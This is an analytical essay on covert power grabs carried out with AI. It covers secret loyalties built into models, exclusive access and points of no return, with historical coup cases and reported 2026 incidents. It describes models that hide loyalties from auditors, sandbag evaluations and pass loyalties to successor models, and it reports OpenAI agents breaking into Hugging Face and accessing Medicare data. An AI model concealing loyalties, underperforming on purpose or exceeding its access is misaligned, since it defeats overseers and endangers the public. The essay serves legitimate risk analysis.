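# The point of no return in a covert AI power grab

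## What a covert AI power grab is and what its point of no return means

A covert AI power grab is an attempt by a small group to take illegitimate control of a state with the help of artificial intelligence (AI), while hiding the attempt from those who could stop it. It differs from AI takeover, the more familiar worry, in that the AI works for human plotters instead of escaping human control and ruling for itself. *Extreme power concentration*, an introduction to the subject from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, notes that some of the dynamics that could let misaligned AI systems (systems with goals their makers did not intend) seize power could also help the humans who control AI systems do so. 80,000 Hours knows of a few dozen people who work on the subject, at a handful of organisations.

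Soldiers and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, according to *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, April 2025), but mature democracies hardly ever have one. Taking power by force requires many people to cooperate. A general who wants to seize the capital has to win over officers, who have to bring their soldiers, and any of those officers or soldiers can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. Even a dictator depends on clerks and workers. The report, published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, argues that such AI would remove this dependence, which could make coups easier. It would also remove most of the people who might give a plot away, so a conspiracy could stay secret for much longer than an ordinary coup can.

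### Who could attempt it, and by what means

According to Forethought, the most likely plotters are the leaders of frontier AI projects (the few organisations that build the most capable systems), heads of state and military officials. Where military force is concerned, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also includes a country's foreign enemies, people at the companies that build the military and people already in office. When someone who already heads the government seizes unchecked power, it is called a self-coup, or executive coup. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, warned the UN Security Council in September 2026 that a single company, individual or country could use powerful AI to impose its interests on others, according to Rai, in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*.

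Nobody can say with much confidence how likely this is. Within the small team at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published guesses range from 2% to 20% for the chance that the head of an AI company uses AI to become dictator, assuming no AI takeover happens first.

The people who could attempt a covert AI power grab start with different powers, and this affects what each has to hide. The head of an AI developer controls the models but no troops, so she has to get her systems into institutions that other people run. A president already lawfully commands the troops, so he can do much of the preparation openly, as procurement or administrative reform, and has to hide only its purpose.

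Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar name three conditions that would make a coup of this kind possible. One is singular loyalty, where AI workers or forces openly obey one leader above the law and institutions. Such a system can go into service without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's illustrations, an army facing a rival power buys robots to replace soldiers, and the head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that they obey his orders. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but leave it unclear which should prevail when the two conflict. In some circumstances, the robots will then carry out an illegal order. Clear rules would help, but they are hard to write because the standards an AI system should follow (laws, norms, instructions, morality) often conflict, and because the authorities disagree about what is legal in a constitutional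 crisis.

An AI system has a secret loyalty if it is disposed to serve one person or group while appearing to serve its users or the law. Forethought thinks the head of an AI project is best placed to create one. He could first replace human researchers with AI systems that obey him, then order these systems to build a loyalty to him into the next generation of models, which would build it into their successors. Eventually the models would design equipment for the army, and that equipment would be loyal to him too. The army could test everything it buys and still miss the loyalty, because the auditors may have weaker AI than the developer or too little access to the models' internals and training data, and because the systems may try hard to pass the tests.

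The remaining condition is exclusive access, meaning that a few people can use far stronger AI capabilities than anyone else. Forethought expects access to become concentrated both across projects and within them. Rising costs, government centralisation and the head start that goes to whoever first automates AI research would reduce the number of projects. Within a project, security rules would keep dangerous capabilities from ordinary staff while a chief executive or senior official demands an exemption. Automated research would also leave fewer employees with a reason to use the newest models. Those with access could also understate their models' capabilities. In 2025 no rule required developers to disclose publicly what their internal models could do, and a secretly loyal model could deliberately underperform when outsiders evaluate it.

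These conditions can reinforce one another. A chief executive with exclusive access to research AI can plant secret loyalties that outsiders lack the skill to find. Secretly loyal advisers can give their principal their best work and everyone else a poorer version, which in effect gives the principal exclusive access. The conditions differ in what an investigator has to uncover. For a secret loyalty, it is the loyalty itself, and for exclusive access, it is the size of the gap. Singular loyalty is visible from the start, so the investigator has to uncover the leader's intention, and evidence of an intention is easier to deny.

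### How much of this exists in late 2026

Forethought says openly that it is describing AI well beyond that of 2025. The report assumes systems that surpass top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Some of these capabilities have since come closer.

Exclusive access has perhaps moved furthest. 80,000 Hours notes that companies already deploy some models without releasing them to the public. In November 2026, PJ Media's opinion column *AI Companies Are Building Models They Barely Understand and Can't Control* relayed an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. According to the report, people inside and outside the companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The motive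 in that debate is safety, but such a policy would still open the gap that Forethought worries about.

The most telling evidence on cyber offence comes from an accident in 2026, when OpenAI's agents exploited vulnerabilities in a testing environment and gained unauthorised access to parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rai reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned in September that a more capable group of misaligned agents might take over large parts of the internet within six to twelve months, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called such incidents early warning shots. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, drew a darker lesson in lectures that November. According to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), the agents followed almost the same arc as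 a takeover attempt would, though they had no ambition to take over and did not treat humans as obstacles. Christiano sees a risk that an out-of-control swarm could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and could even succeed. His forecast concerns AI acting without human plotters, but a state vulnerable to such a swarm would presumably be no safer if people were directing it.

The only known secret loyalties are narrow ones that researchers deliberately gave to small test models. Auditors who could only question the models had trouble detecting these loyalties, according to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*. Nobody has shown a model with a broad loyalty that it pursues strategically and can pass on to the next generation of models.

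The main thing an AI power grab lacks is soldiers, because armies in late 2026 still consist mostly of people. Forethought judged in 2025 that military AI was neither autonomous nor widespread enough for a hacker to stage a coup with it. Institutions also change more slowly than models do. "You can't just drop a superintelligent computer into military or government structures," Andrea Castagna, an AI policy researcher in Brussels, said in eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*. He may well be right about the pace, but his remark applies less to a head of state, who is already inside those structures and can order them to adopt AI.

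### Four moments that "too late" can mean

People who say it would be too late to stop a plot may mean any of four moments. Commitment is the moment when the plotters can no longer back out, because what they have already done would ruin them if it came to light. The point of no return is roughly the moment after which exposure no longer helps. Exposure means that credible evidence of the attempt reaches outsiders who could act on it. Open takeover is the moment when the plotters visibly hold power. Lock-in is the moment when their hold on power has become indefinite.

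Commitment, the point of no return, open takeover and lock-in can be far apart, as an invented case shows. In January the head of an AI developer orders her systems to plant a loyalty to herself in the software of an army's new autonomous vehicles. This is commitment, because a log she cannot erase records the order, and from then on she faces prison if anyone reads it, whatever she does next. The vehicles reach the barracks over the summer, and the point of no return comes in August, when they outnumber the human units near the capital. If a newspaper had printed the log in May, the defence ministry would have cancelled the delivery. By September the same story would cause outrage but little else, because only she can switch the vehicles off. The open takeover comes in December, when she declares herself head of state. Lock-in may be years away or may never happen.

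The order of events depends on the details. If she left no log and planted the loyalty as insurance, with no settled plan to use it, she could still have it quietly removed in September and walk away. The point of no return would then have passed before she had committed herself to anything. This case is plausible, since Forethought suspects that many people who might seize power are opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance. The plotter could also be a president who declares an emergency in March, after a cyber-attack that his own AI systems staged. From then on he openly rules by decree, and most people think it lawful. But his army is still human, and proof in June that he faked the attack would bring him down. The point of no return comes in October, when machines loyal to him have replaced the garrison, seven months after he openly took power.

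"Lock-in" needs the most care, because writers can easily use the term too loosely. Entrenchment lies between open takeover and lock-in. An entrenched regime can defeat the expected attempts to remove it, but it can still fall to something unexpected. 80,000 Hours makes a similar distinction, noting that a successful grab over one institution, even a powerful government, may still be a long way from control over all the important decisions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, argues that concentrated power does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who claims permanence has to explain why the available means of correction fail.

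### A definition

"Exposure no longer helps" is too loose to argue about. Two probabilities make it exact. Let S(t) be the chance that the attempt is stopped if exposure comes at time t. Let N(t) be the chance that it is stopped if exposure never comes. Both assume that the secret has held until t, and "stopped" means that the plotters fail to reach entrenchment. N(t) is rarely zero. The plotters may quarrel, a planted loyalty may not survive a software update, or a routine purchasing rule may block a delivery without anyone suspecting a thing. The value of exposure at time t is the difference:

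V(t) = S(t) − N(t)

For a chosen small threshold ε, the point of no return is the earliest time T such that V(t) stays below ε from T onwards.

In the case of the army vehicles, suppose that exposing the plot in May would have raised the chance of stopping it from 25% to 80%, a gain of 55 percentage points. By September, exposure would raise the chance only from 10% to 13%, a gain of 3 points. The plot is then past the point of no return if the threshold is 5 points, but not if it is 1 point. Someone who thinks a 3-point better chance of saving a constitution is worth a prison sentence would still leak the log. The threshold is therefore a judgement about what is at stake, and any claim that a plot has passed the point of no return should state it.

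The subtraction matters because S(t) alone can mislead. A bungled plot might have a 60% chance of failing if exposed and a 58% chance otherwise. With a threshold of 5 percentage points, it is past the point of no return even though it will probably fail, because exposure would change almost nothing. A well-run plot might have a 10% chance of failing if exposed and a 1% chance otherwise. It will most likely succeed either way, but it has not reached the point of no return, because exposure would raise its chance of failure by 9 points. The difference can even be negative, since exposure may push frightened plotters to strike early when they would have fallen out after a few more weeks of secrecy.

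The definition also requires that the value of exposure stay below the threshold, because that value can fall and then recover. Early in a plot, there may be too little evidence for anyone to believe it exists, so exposing it then would achieve nothing. The value rises as evidence accumulates. Later it may fall while a parliament is in recess, then rise again when a rival developer catches up and can inspect the suspect models. A commenter on *AI timelines and points of no return* asked how a point can be one of no return if it depends on political will, which comes and goes. Under this definition, a temporary low does not count as a point of no return.

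Whether T has passed depends on what would happen at every later moment, so people living through the events can only forecast it, not observe it. A potential whistleblower who concludes that it is too late may be mistaking a temporary drop in the chances of stopping the power grab for a permanent one.

The secrecy window is the time from the plotters' first incriminating step to the point of no return. The response time is the time from exposure until a countermeasure takes effect. S(t) falls in large part because the response time comes to exceed the time left to stop the plot.

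### Kokotajlo's argument, and an objection to it

The idea that the decisive date comes before the visible one predates the literature on AI coups. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, applied it to takeover by AI systems in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020). He noticed that people were planning their careers around the year in which they expected AI to seize control. He thought they should instead plan around "the day we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk", which might come years earlier. Someone who spends those years collecting credentials could finish too late to reduce the risk much.

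Kokotajlo gave three examples in which it is already too late to change the outcome, though the world still looks normal. In the first, a superhuman AI agent is safely confined, but nobody knows how to align it, others will soon build their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. In the second, narrow AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow them down. In the third, AI persuasion tools have wrecked public debate so badly that no government or developer will take the risk seriously. He found the same idea in the work of Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk. Ord's advice is to focus on the time when people can still do something about a catastrophe, which may be well before it happens.

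The argument also applies to human plotters, and Forethought describes a case that fits it closely. If an executive has already corrupted the AI systems inside his own company, the crucial time to prevent a secret loyalty may be long before the army starts buying anything, and even the strictest audit at the time of purchase could come too late. In one respect the argument is stronger for human plotters. In Kokotajlo's examples, the gap between the decisive date and the visible one is a by-product of how events unfold, but a competent plotter will create that gap on purpose, by putting off every visible step until she believes that exposure can no longer hurt her. The open takeover then comes after the point of no return, unless she misjudges and the public sees the plot while it can still be stopped.

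In a comment on the essay, Zack Davis agreed that the time to prevent an outcome is before it happens, but objected that Kokotajlo treated the point of no return as a fact about the world rather than about somebody's plan. He gave the example of a one-kilogram ball in free fall. The point after which nothing can stop it from hitting the ground depends on what there is to catch it with. Falling from rest, the ball gains 9.8 kg·m/s of momentum every second, so a net that can withstand up to 19.6 kg·m/s can catch it for the first two seconds, and a net twice as strong can catch it for the first four. Davis added that it would be odd to look up the point of no return first and use it to decide how strong a net to buy.

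Davis also objected to the word "point". Influence over events usually declines gradually and through many channels at once, and he saw no reason to expect it to collapse on an identifiable day. If it did, that would be surprising and would need an explanation. A pessimist about AI could just as well say that most of the influence had already been lost, some of it when OpenAI was founded and some in 1960, when Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, did not set aside his other work to focus on the problem.

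Kokotajlo replied that he had always agreed with nearly all of this. In his essay he had tied the point to a "we", a particular group with a certain amount of influence, and had conceded that the loss might be gradual. His definition left out losses in the distant past because he measured from the influence that people have now, so the point comes when what little remains is mostly gone. He offered to label the idea a toy model if that would help. Davis was not satisfied. He thought that the gradual loss was the underlying reality and the single date at best an approximation to it, whereas the essay mentioned gradual loss almost as an afterthought.

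Davis has the stronger argument about what the concept means, but Kokotajlo's practical advice still holds. The definition in terms of S(t) and N(t) covers the net example, because S(t) is undefined until someone specifies who responds and with what. It also turns the objection about gradual loss into a factual question about how quickly the value of exposure falls. Suppose it falls in a straight line from 40 points to zero over 20 months. A threshold of 10 points puts the point of no return at 15 months, a threshold of 5 points at 17.5 months, and a threshold of 1 point at 19.5 months. The date varies by 4.5 months depending on the threshold, so "point" is too precise a word. If the value instead stays at 40 points until one shipment of loyal machines arrives, then drops to zero within a week, every sensible threshold gives the same week. Some plots may therefore have a sharp point of no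 return and others a gradual one, depending on whether a single event removes most of what the responders could have used.

The same plot will also have different points of no return for different responders. In the army vehicles example, the company's board could have dismissed its chief executive in January, but perhaps not in April, once the AI systems that ran the company obeyed only her. The defence ministry could cancel the contract until the vehicles arrived. A foreign government able to disable the data centres that the vehicles rely on might still have a useful response in November, if it were willing to use it. "It was too late by August" is therefore true for the ministry and false for the foreign government, while the board may have lost its chance months earlier. To be checkable, the claim has to specify who could respond, how, and how much difference a warning would make. For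 example, after the August delivery, publishing the log would add less than 5 percentage points to the chance that the ministry and the remaining human units stop the chief executive before she is entrenched, using cancellation, arrest and their own weapons.

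## How exposure stops a power grab, and how long that takes

For a leaked log to lead to an arrest or a cancelled contract, people have to believe it, and enough of them have to know that others believe it too. Someone with authority or strength then has to decide to act, and whoever receives the order has to carry it out before the plotters finish. S(t), the chance of stopping the attempt if it is exposed at time t, depends on all of these steps. An attempt can pass the point of no return because one step has become nearly impossible, even if the others would still succeed.

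### From evidence to action

Whether people believe the evidence depends on how easily the plotters can deny it, and AI makes denial easier. Once anyone can produce a convincing video or a forged server log, a plotter can claim that real evidence is fake, and officials may spend weeks finding out who is right. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, also worried that technological change could become too fast for people to understand what is going on. Powerful people could deliberately add to the confusion and undermine the tools others use to make sense of events.

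AI can also help investigators. In 2026, OpenAI used AI models to search 50 petabytes of logs for past misbehaviour by its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). No human team could read that much. But the search is only as reliable as the models doing it, and a model with a secret loyalty could leave out a crucial entry.

People who privately believe that a power grab is under way often won't act unless they know that others believe it too. A minister who has read the log may do nothing if she thinks her colleagues haven't seen it, and few citizens will join a demonstration that they expect to be empty. Soldiers deciding whether to join a coup have the same difficulty. These people lack common knowledge, meaning a fact that everyone knows, that everyone knows the others know, and so on. A cabinet can create it by holding a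 meeting, but a whole population needs a source of news that many people follow and know that others follow. If most people got their news from private conversations with AI assistants, they would be unsure what their neighbours had heard, even if the assistants answered honestly. Whoever controlled the assistants could also play the story down for most users.

The decision to act has to come from someone who has the power to give an order and expects others to obey it. Officials often find it safer to wait, because a minister is more likely to lose her job for arresting an innocent chief executive than for asking for another report. An AI adviser secretly loyal to the plotter could exploit this by recommending further investigation, which would look prudent. Hadshar also points out that AI systems may by then have replaced many of the government and court staff who would have objected, and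 that these systems may have no good way to blow the whistle. An honest AI adviser could help a great deal, for instance by checking the evidence overnight and having the warrant ready in the morning.

Carrying out the order takes enough time and people or machines that will obey the responder. Forethought warns that strikes and civil disobedience, which citizens could once count on if officials failed them, might become less effective against rulers who can replace strikers with AI workers. Responders can use AI as well. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, with help from a Chinese open-weight model, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Anyone can download an open-weight model and keep running it on their own machines without the developer's permission, which would matter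 if the developer were the plotter.

### Two toy calculations

Both calculations are illustrations with invented numbers. In the first, a defence ministry is the only responder. It has a 0.9 chance of believing the evidence, a 0.8 chance of deciding to act if it believes, and a 0.9 chance of carrying out the decision in time. (The 0.8 includes the effect of common knowledge, since officials who doubt that others know will hesitate.) The ministry has to get through all of these steps, so the chances multiply:

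0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648, or about 0.65

Now suppose that machines loyal to the plotter replace the garrison, and the chance of carrying out the decision falls to 0.05:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.036

The officials are as well informed and as determined as before, but they now succeed less than 4% of the time. Better evidence would hardly help, because even if they were certain to believe it and act, their chance of success would only rise to 5%. If the plot had no chance of failing on its own and the ministry's position never recovered, the plot would be past the point of no return for this ministry at a threshold of 5 percentage points.

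A plotter therefore needs to block only one step. She can let newspapers report the plot if nobody can carry out the resulting order to stop it. Defenders gain little from improving a step that already works well while another is almost certain to fail.

Most states have several possible responders. In the second calculation, a court, an army command and a foreign government each have a 0.3 chance of stopping the plot, and one success is enough. If their chances are independent, the probability that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, so the probability that at least one succeeds is about 0.66. Together, these three weak responders are as likely to stop the plot as the ministry was before it lost the garrison.

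But the responders may not be independent. Suppose that the court, the army and the foreign government all rely on the same AI provider to check the evidence, and that whenever its models mislead one of them, they mislead the others. The three responders then succeed or fail together, and the total is 0.3, the same as with one responder. The figure would probably be lower if the provider were the plotter's own company, because she could influence every check.

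Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, and in this example independence makes a difference of 36 percentage points. Providers may not be independent even if they are separate companies, since their models may run in the same data centres or share the same flaws. Institutions can also depend on one another in ways unrelated to AI, and Peru in the 1990s is a well-documented case.

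### Peru in 2000

Alberto Fujimori became president of Peru in 1990. Two years later he closed Congress and suspended the constitution in a self-coup. Elections returned in 1995, and in May 2000 he won a third term in a vote widely regarded as rigged. His intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, left the courts, the opposition parties and the private press in place and bribed the people who ran them. He demanded receipts and secretly filmed many of the payments, so he had evidence against anyone who might turn on him. The tapes could also have destroyed Fujimori, so Fujimori could not dismiss him.

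McMillan and Zoido (2004), in *How to Subvert Democracy*, used these records to work out how much it cost to disable each check on the government. Their data cover 1998 to 2000, when Montesinos was trying to secure the third term. They had transcripts from 66 of his meetings, a set of bribe receipts, testimony to congressional investigators and the work of Peruvian journalists. They also interviewed former officials, journalists and the two chief prosecutors. The sample is not random. Congress held more than 1,600 tapes and had published only a fraction of them, and the figures for judges are especially patchy.

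| Whom Montesinos bribed | Usual monthly bribe | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | under $300,000 |
| Judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | about $250,000 (a guess) |
| Television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million for each of the three largest | over $3 million |

A television owner typically received about a hundred times as much as a politician, and a politician somewhat more than a judge. McMillan and Zoido infer that television was the strongest check on the regime, and give two reasons why its owners received so much.

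One is that Montesinos had more bargaining power with politicians and judges than with television channels. Fujimori's party had won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress, so he needed ten more votes for a majority and could seek them from any of the 69 opposition members. He paid twelve to change parties and five to stay in their own parties as informants. The twelve gave him two more votes than he needed, so no single politician could demand a very large bribe. In the Supreme Court he needed only three of the five judges. But he had to buy every widely watched television channel, because any channel that refused could broadcast the story by itself.

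The other reason is that television creates common knowledge. McMillan and Zoido regard the citizens as the ultimate constraint on a government, but each citizen benefits from resisting only if many others resist too. Through television, everyone learns of an abuse and also learns that the rest of the country has heard. Montesinos understood this. He said a rival candidate's press conference "never existed" after claiming that no television channel had shown it.

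They express the argument in a small model. Let W(M, J) be what control is worth to Montesinos, where M is 1 if he controls the media and 0 if he does not, and J does the same for the judiciary. Their claim is that

W(1, 1) > W(1, 0) > 0, while W(0, 1) = 0

Controlling the media helps a regime even if it doesn't control the courts, and helps more if it does, but controlling the courts without the media doesn't help. The checks also depend on one another. Honest judges could not expose the corrupt ones because no large channel would have aired their accusations. When the owner of the second-largest channel broadcast investigations of the regime in 1997, the government took away his citizenship, which he legally needed to own a channel, and a compliant judge handed the channel to the minority shareholders. When three responders depend on one another like this, the chance that at least one responds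 is closer to the toy calculation's 0.3 than to its 0.66.

Bribes are an imperfect measure of how strong a check is, because they also reflect what the seller can demand. Television owners were richer than judges, so it took more to tempt them, although McMillan and Zoido reply that the channels were heavily in debt. Bribes also reflect what Montesinos believed, and he could be wrong. He paid nothing to Canal N, a cable channel with only tens of thousands of subscribers, which had shown the press conference he said never existed. Its owners may have been unwilling to sell, or he may have thought it harmless.

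Canal N ruined Montesinos by repeatedly broadcasting a tape of him paying a congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to join Fujimori's side. His bookkeeper had taken the tape from his office, and opposition congressmen showed it to the press on 14 September 2000. Montesinos ordered the owners of the other channels to play the story down, but activists had put up large screens in the streets, and the other channels soon broadcast the tape too. For years he had been able to answer published accusations of corruption with denials and counter-accusations, but he could not do that with a film of himself handing over the money.

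Two days after the broadcast, Fujimori said he would dismantle the intelligence service and hold new elections in which he would not run, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Attacks on the Press 2000* (2001). One opponent complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Fujimori Has Peru Waiting, Wondering* that the president's side was not talking about a transition, and said he should resign. The armed forces kept quiet until 21 September, according to Fox News' *Timeline*. Montesinos had filled all 17 top military posts with his own appointees, most of them old classmates. He still fled to Panama that month, and Fujimori resigned from a hotel in Tokyo on 19 November, as *The Permanent Coup* (2019) recounts. The Sun Daily's *Peru's rollercoaster of political upheaval* reports that Congress removed him for "moral incapacity".

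The video was one of several causes of the government's fall. Economic growth had averaged only 1.2% a year since 1998, and the rigged election had already brought people onto the streets. *The Fall of the Alberto Fujimori Government*, an article on the transition, argues that existing electoral and institutional rules also contributed.

Similar evidence failed to bring down Ukraine's president, Leonid Kuchma, in the same year. An opposition politician released secret recordings from Kuchma's office, in which the president could be heard ordering officials to manipulate the vote. The tapes also contained talk of getting rid of an investigative journalist, whose beheaded body was found in a forest. Kuchma controlled the newspapers and television, so the transcripts appeared on the internet. Thousands of people protested, but he waited for the protests to end and stayed in power. McMillan and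 Zoido conclude that common knowledge can prepare the way for an overthrow but does not guarantee one.

A covert AI power grab would lack some of the conditions that made exposure work in Peru. Montesinos dealt with more than 1,600 people, and one of them took the tape. A plotter who relied on AI systems would need far fewer accomplices and no bookkeeper. Montesinos also made the tapes to keep a hold over people who might desert him. A plotter would have no need to blackmail loyal AI systems, though the systems may still leave logs. Once the story was out, the television owners saw that Montesinos was losing and abandoned him. AI systems loyal to one person might keep obeying that person even after the plot was exposed.

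### Response time

Fujimori stayed in office for 66 days after the broadcast. He had no means of using that time to put himself out of reach, but a plotter who was waiting for a last shipment of machines would have. The response time, from exposure until a countermeasure takes effect, therefore sets the real deadline. If C is the date on which the plotters get out of a responder's reach, and R is the response time, exposure has to come no later than

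C − R

In the invented case of the army vehicles secretly loyal to the head of an AI developer, suppose the vehicles outnumber the human units from 15 August. If the defence ministry could disable them overnight, a newspaper could print the log on 14 August and still save the constitution. If the ministry needs six weeks to authenticate the log, get a cabinet decision and stop the deliveries, the newspaper has to print it by 4 July. Someone who leaks it on 1 August will see that the vehicles are still in the minority and think there is time, but the ministry won't be able to finish by 15 August.

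The plotter can also read the newspaper report, and if she reacts by bringing the last deliveries forward two weeks, the deadline moves to 20 June. She therefore has a good reason to prepare the final steps early, so that she can take them quickly if someone talks. AI would probably help her more than it helps the ministry, because software can work through the night, while a court has to give notice of a hearing and a cabinet has to meet.

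Nobody knows the response time in advance, so the deadline is uncertain. Suppose the response is equally likely to take any length of time from four to twelve weeks. With ten weeks left, the ministry has a 75% chance of finishing in time. With six weeks left it has a 25% chance, and with four weeks left it has none. If these figures replace the 0.9 for carrying out the decision in the toy calculation, the ministry's overall chance is 0.54 with ten weeks left, 0.18 with six and zero with four. The chance of carrying out an order can therefore fall to zero even if no robot has refused to obey.

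Some responses are much faster. In 2024, South Korea's parliament voted to lift martial law within hours, but the president had declared it on television, so nobody had to establish that it was happening. With a covert attempt, much of the response time may go to establishing that a power grab is under way.

### Delays in the AI incidents of 2026

There is no record of how long a state takes to respond to a covert AI power grab, but two incidents in 2026 give some idea of how long organisations can take to notice that AI systems are misbehaving and to tell the people affected. Neither was a power grab. In both, OpenAI's agents were looking for ways to solve their assigned tasks, and no human plotter was directing them.

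The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that it discovered suspicious activity on 19 July. It connected this activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, and told the public the next day.

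OpenAI didn't know where the attack had come from either. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether it was one of the victims. Four days later it asked for help revoking some login credentials that its investigators had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that the attack was its own.

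There had been earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to agents in a cybersecurity test. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. The responders took the service offline, but testing resumed on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began four days later. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time how significant the agents' messages to each other were.

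OpenAI's staff believed the 27 June alert and correctly identified its source, but they made a poor decision and did not adequately share what different people knew. Stopping the run might not have prevented the attack, which relied on a separate vulnerability, but OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

Hugging Face ended the attack before it knew who the attacker was. That is encouraging for responders who only have to shut out an intruder, but less so for a ministry that has to know whom to arrest or which of its suppliers it can no longer trust.

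The second incident took much longer to come out. On 18 June, an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI learnt of the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). That was 84 days after it happened.

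Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that, according to documents tabled in parliament, OpenAI had an internal record of the breach by 12 August, about 55 days after it happened. The company took another 29 days to tell anyone in Canberra, which it did by email. According to Information Age, it had wanted to gather more facts before it wrote. Nobody noticed the email until the following day, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. At a parliamentary inquiry in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email, and said the company had learnt "it is better to inform, even with partial information."

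In a power grab, the first 84 days would have come before exposure and lengthened the secrecy window, because no outsider who could act had any evidence. The response time would have begun only on 10 September, and getting the message to the prime minister's office would have taken the first nine days of it.

A real plot would probably stay hidden for longer than these accidents did. OpenAI looked for the breaches and reported them itself, which a chief executive who had ordered them would not do. Once the evidence was out, officials would presumably treat signs of a coup more urgently than an email about health statistics, but it is hard to guess how much faster they would move, especially if the plotters were contesting the evidence.

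## Control of armed force

In the army vehicle case, the point of no return came when the plotter's machines outnumbered the human units near the capital. Past coups suggest that she might not need a majority. Forethought notes that plotters have taken countries with only a few battalions when they could keep the rest of the army from intervening. If the same is true of machines, it could be too late to stop the plot by exposing it even while most of the army still nominally belongs to the government.

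Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, found this hard to believe. In the episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he told Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report, that someone with two thirds of an army ought to beat someone with one third. Davidson agreed, as long as the two thirds know they are all on the same side, which they usually don't. Suppose a tenth of the army storms the main buildings, threatens the key commanders into silence and announces on the radio that the army supports it. The other soldiers hear no one deny this, so each may conclude that everyone else has changed sides. A soldier who wants to resist would have to risk asking his comrades whether they feel the same.

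### Coups as coordination

Davidson's account comes from the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) draws on a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. He studied seven attempts in Ghana especially closely.

Singh disagrees with scholars who treated coups as battles, which the stronger and more skilful side wins, or as elections among officers, which the more popular side wins. Soldiers on either side want to go on living in the same country, so they rarely fight to the end. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their politics had little effect on which side they backed. They were thinking of themselves and their men, so they joined the side they expected to win.

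Singh therefore describes a coup as a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). He uses a version that game theorists call the battle of the sexes, in which the players prefer different outcomes but would all rather agree than clash. In an example with invented numbers, Colonel A wants the plotters to win and Colonel B wants the government to win. Each colonel gets 2 if they both back his preferred side, 1 if they both back the other side, and 0 if they shoot at each other.

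| | B backs the plotters | B backs the government |
|---|---|---|
| A backs the plotters | A gets 2, B gets 1 | both get 0 |
| A backs the government | both get 0 | A gets 1, B gets 2 |

Let q be B's estimate of the chance that A will back the plotters. Backing the plotters is then worth q × 1 to B, and backing the government is worth (1 − q) × 2. He joins the plotters if

q > 2(1 − q), which means q > 2/3

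If a radio broadcast convinces B that A is 70% likely to join the coup, B will join too, even though he dislikes it. If a rival broadcast then lowers his estimate to 60%, he will stay with the government. His decision changes even though neither colonel has changed his opinion of the government and no forces have moved. Exposure can therefore still matter late in a conventional coup, because a plot that rests on a bluff can collapse once officers learn that their colleagues haven't joined it.

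Plotters have several ways of raising q. A general may call the senior commanders to a meeting and announce that everyone in the room has already agreed. If no one objects, each commander takes the others' silence for consent. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to Sutton's (2016) review of the book *Seizing Power*. Generals can do this more easily than junior officers, and coups led from the top do succeed more often. Plotters also occupy buildings of little military use. Singh explained in On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* that a parliament building matters as a symbol of who is in charge. He added that the strongest plotters hardly have to use force.

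### Moscow, August 1991

The attempted coup in the Soviet Union is a hard test for Singh's theory, because the plotters seemed to have everything they needed. On 19 August 1991 a committee of eight senior officials, including the vice-president, the prime minister, the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the security service, announced that it had taken charge of the country. They had confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday residence in Crimea, and sent tanks into Moscow. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, all the high-level officers supported the coup.

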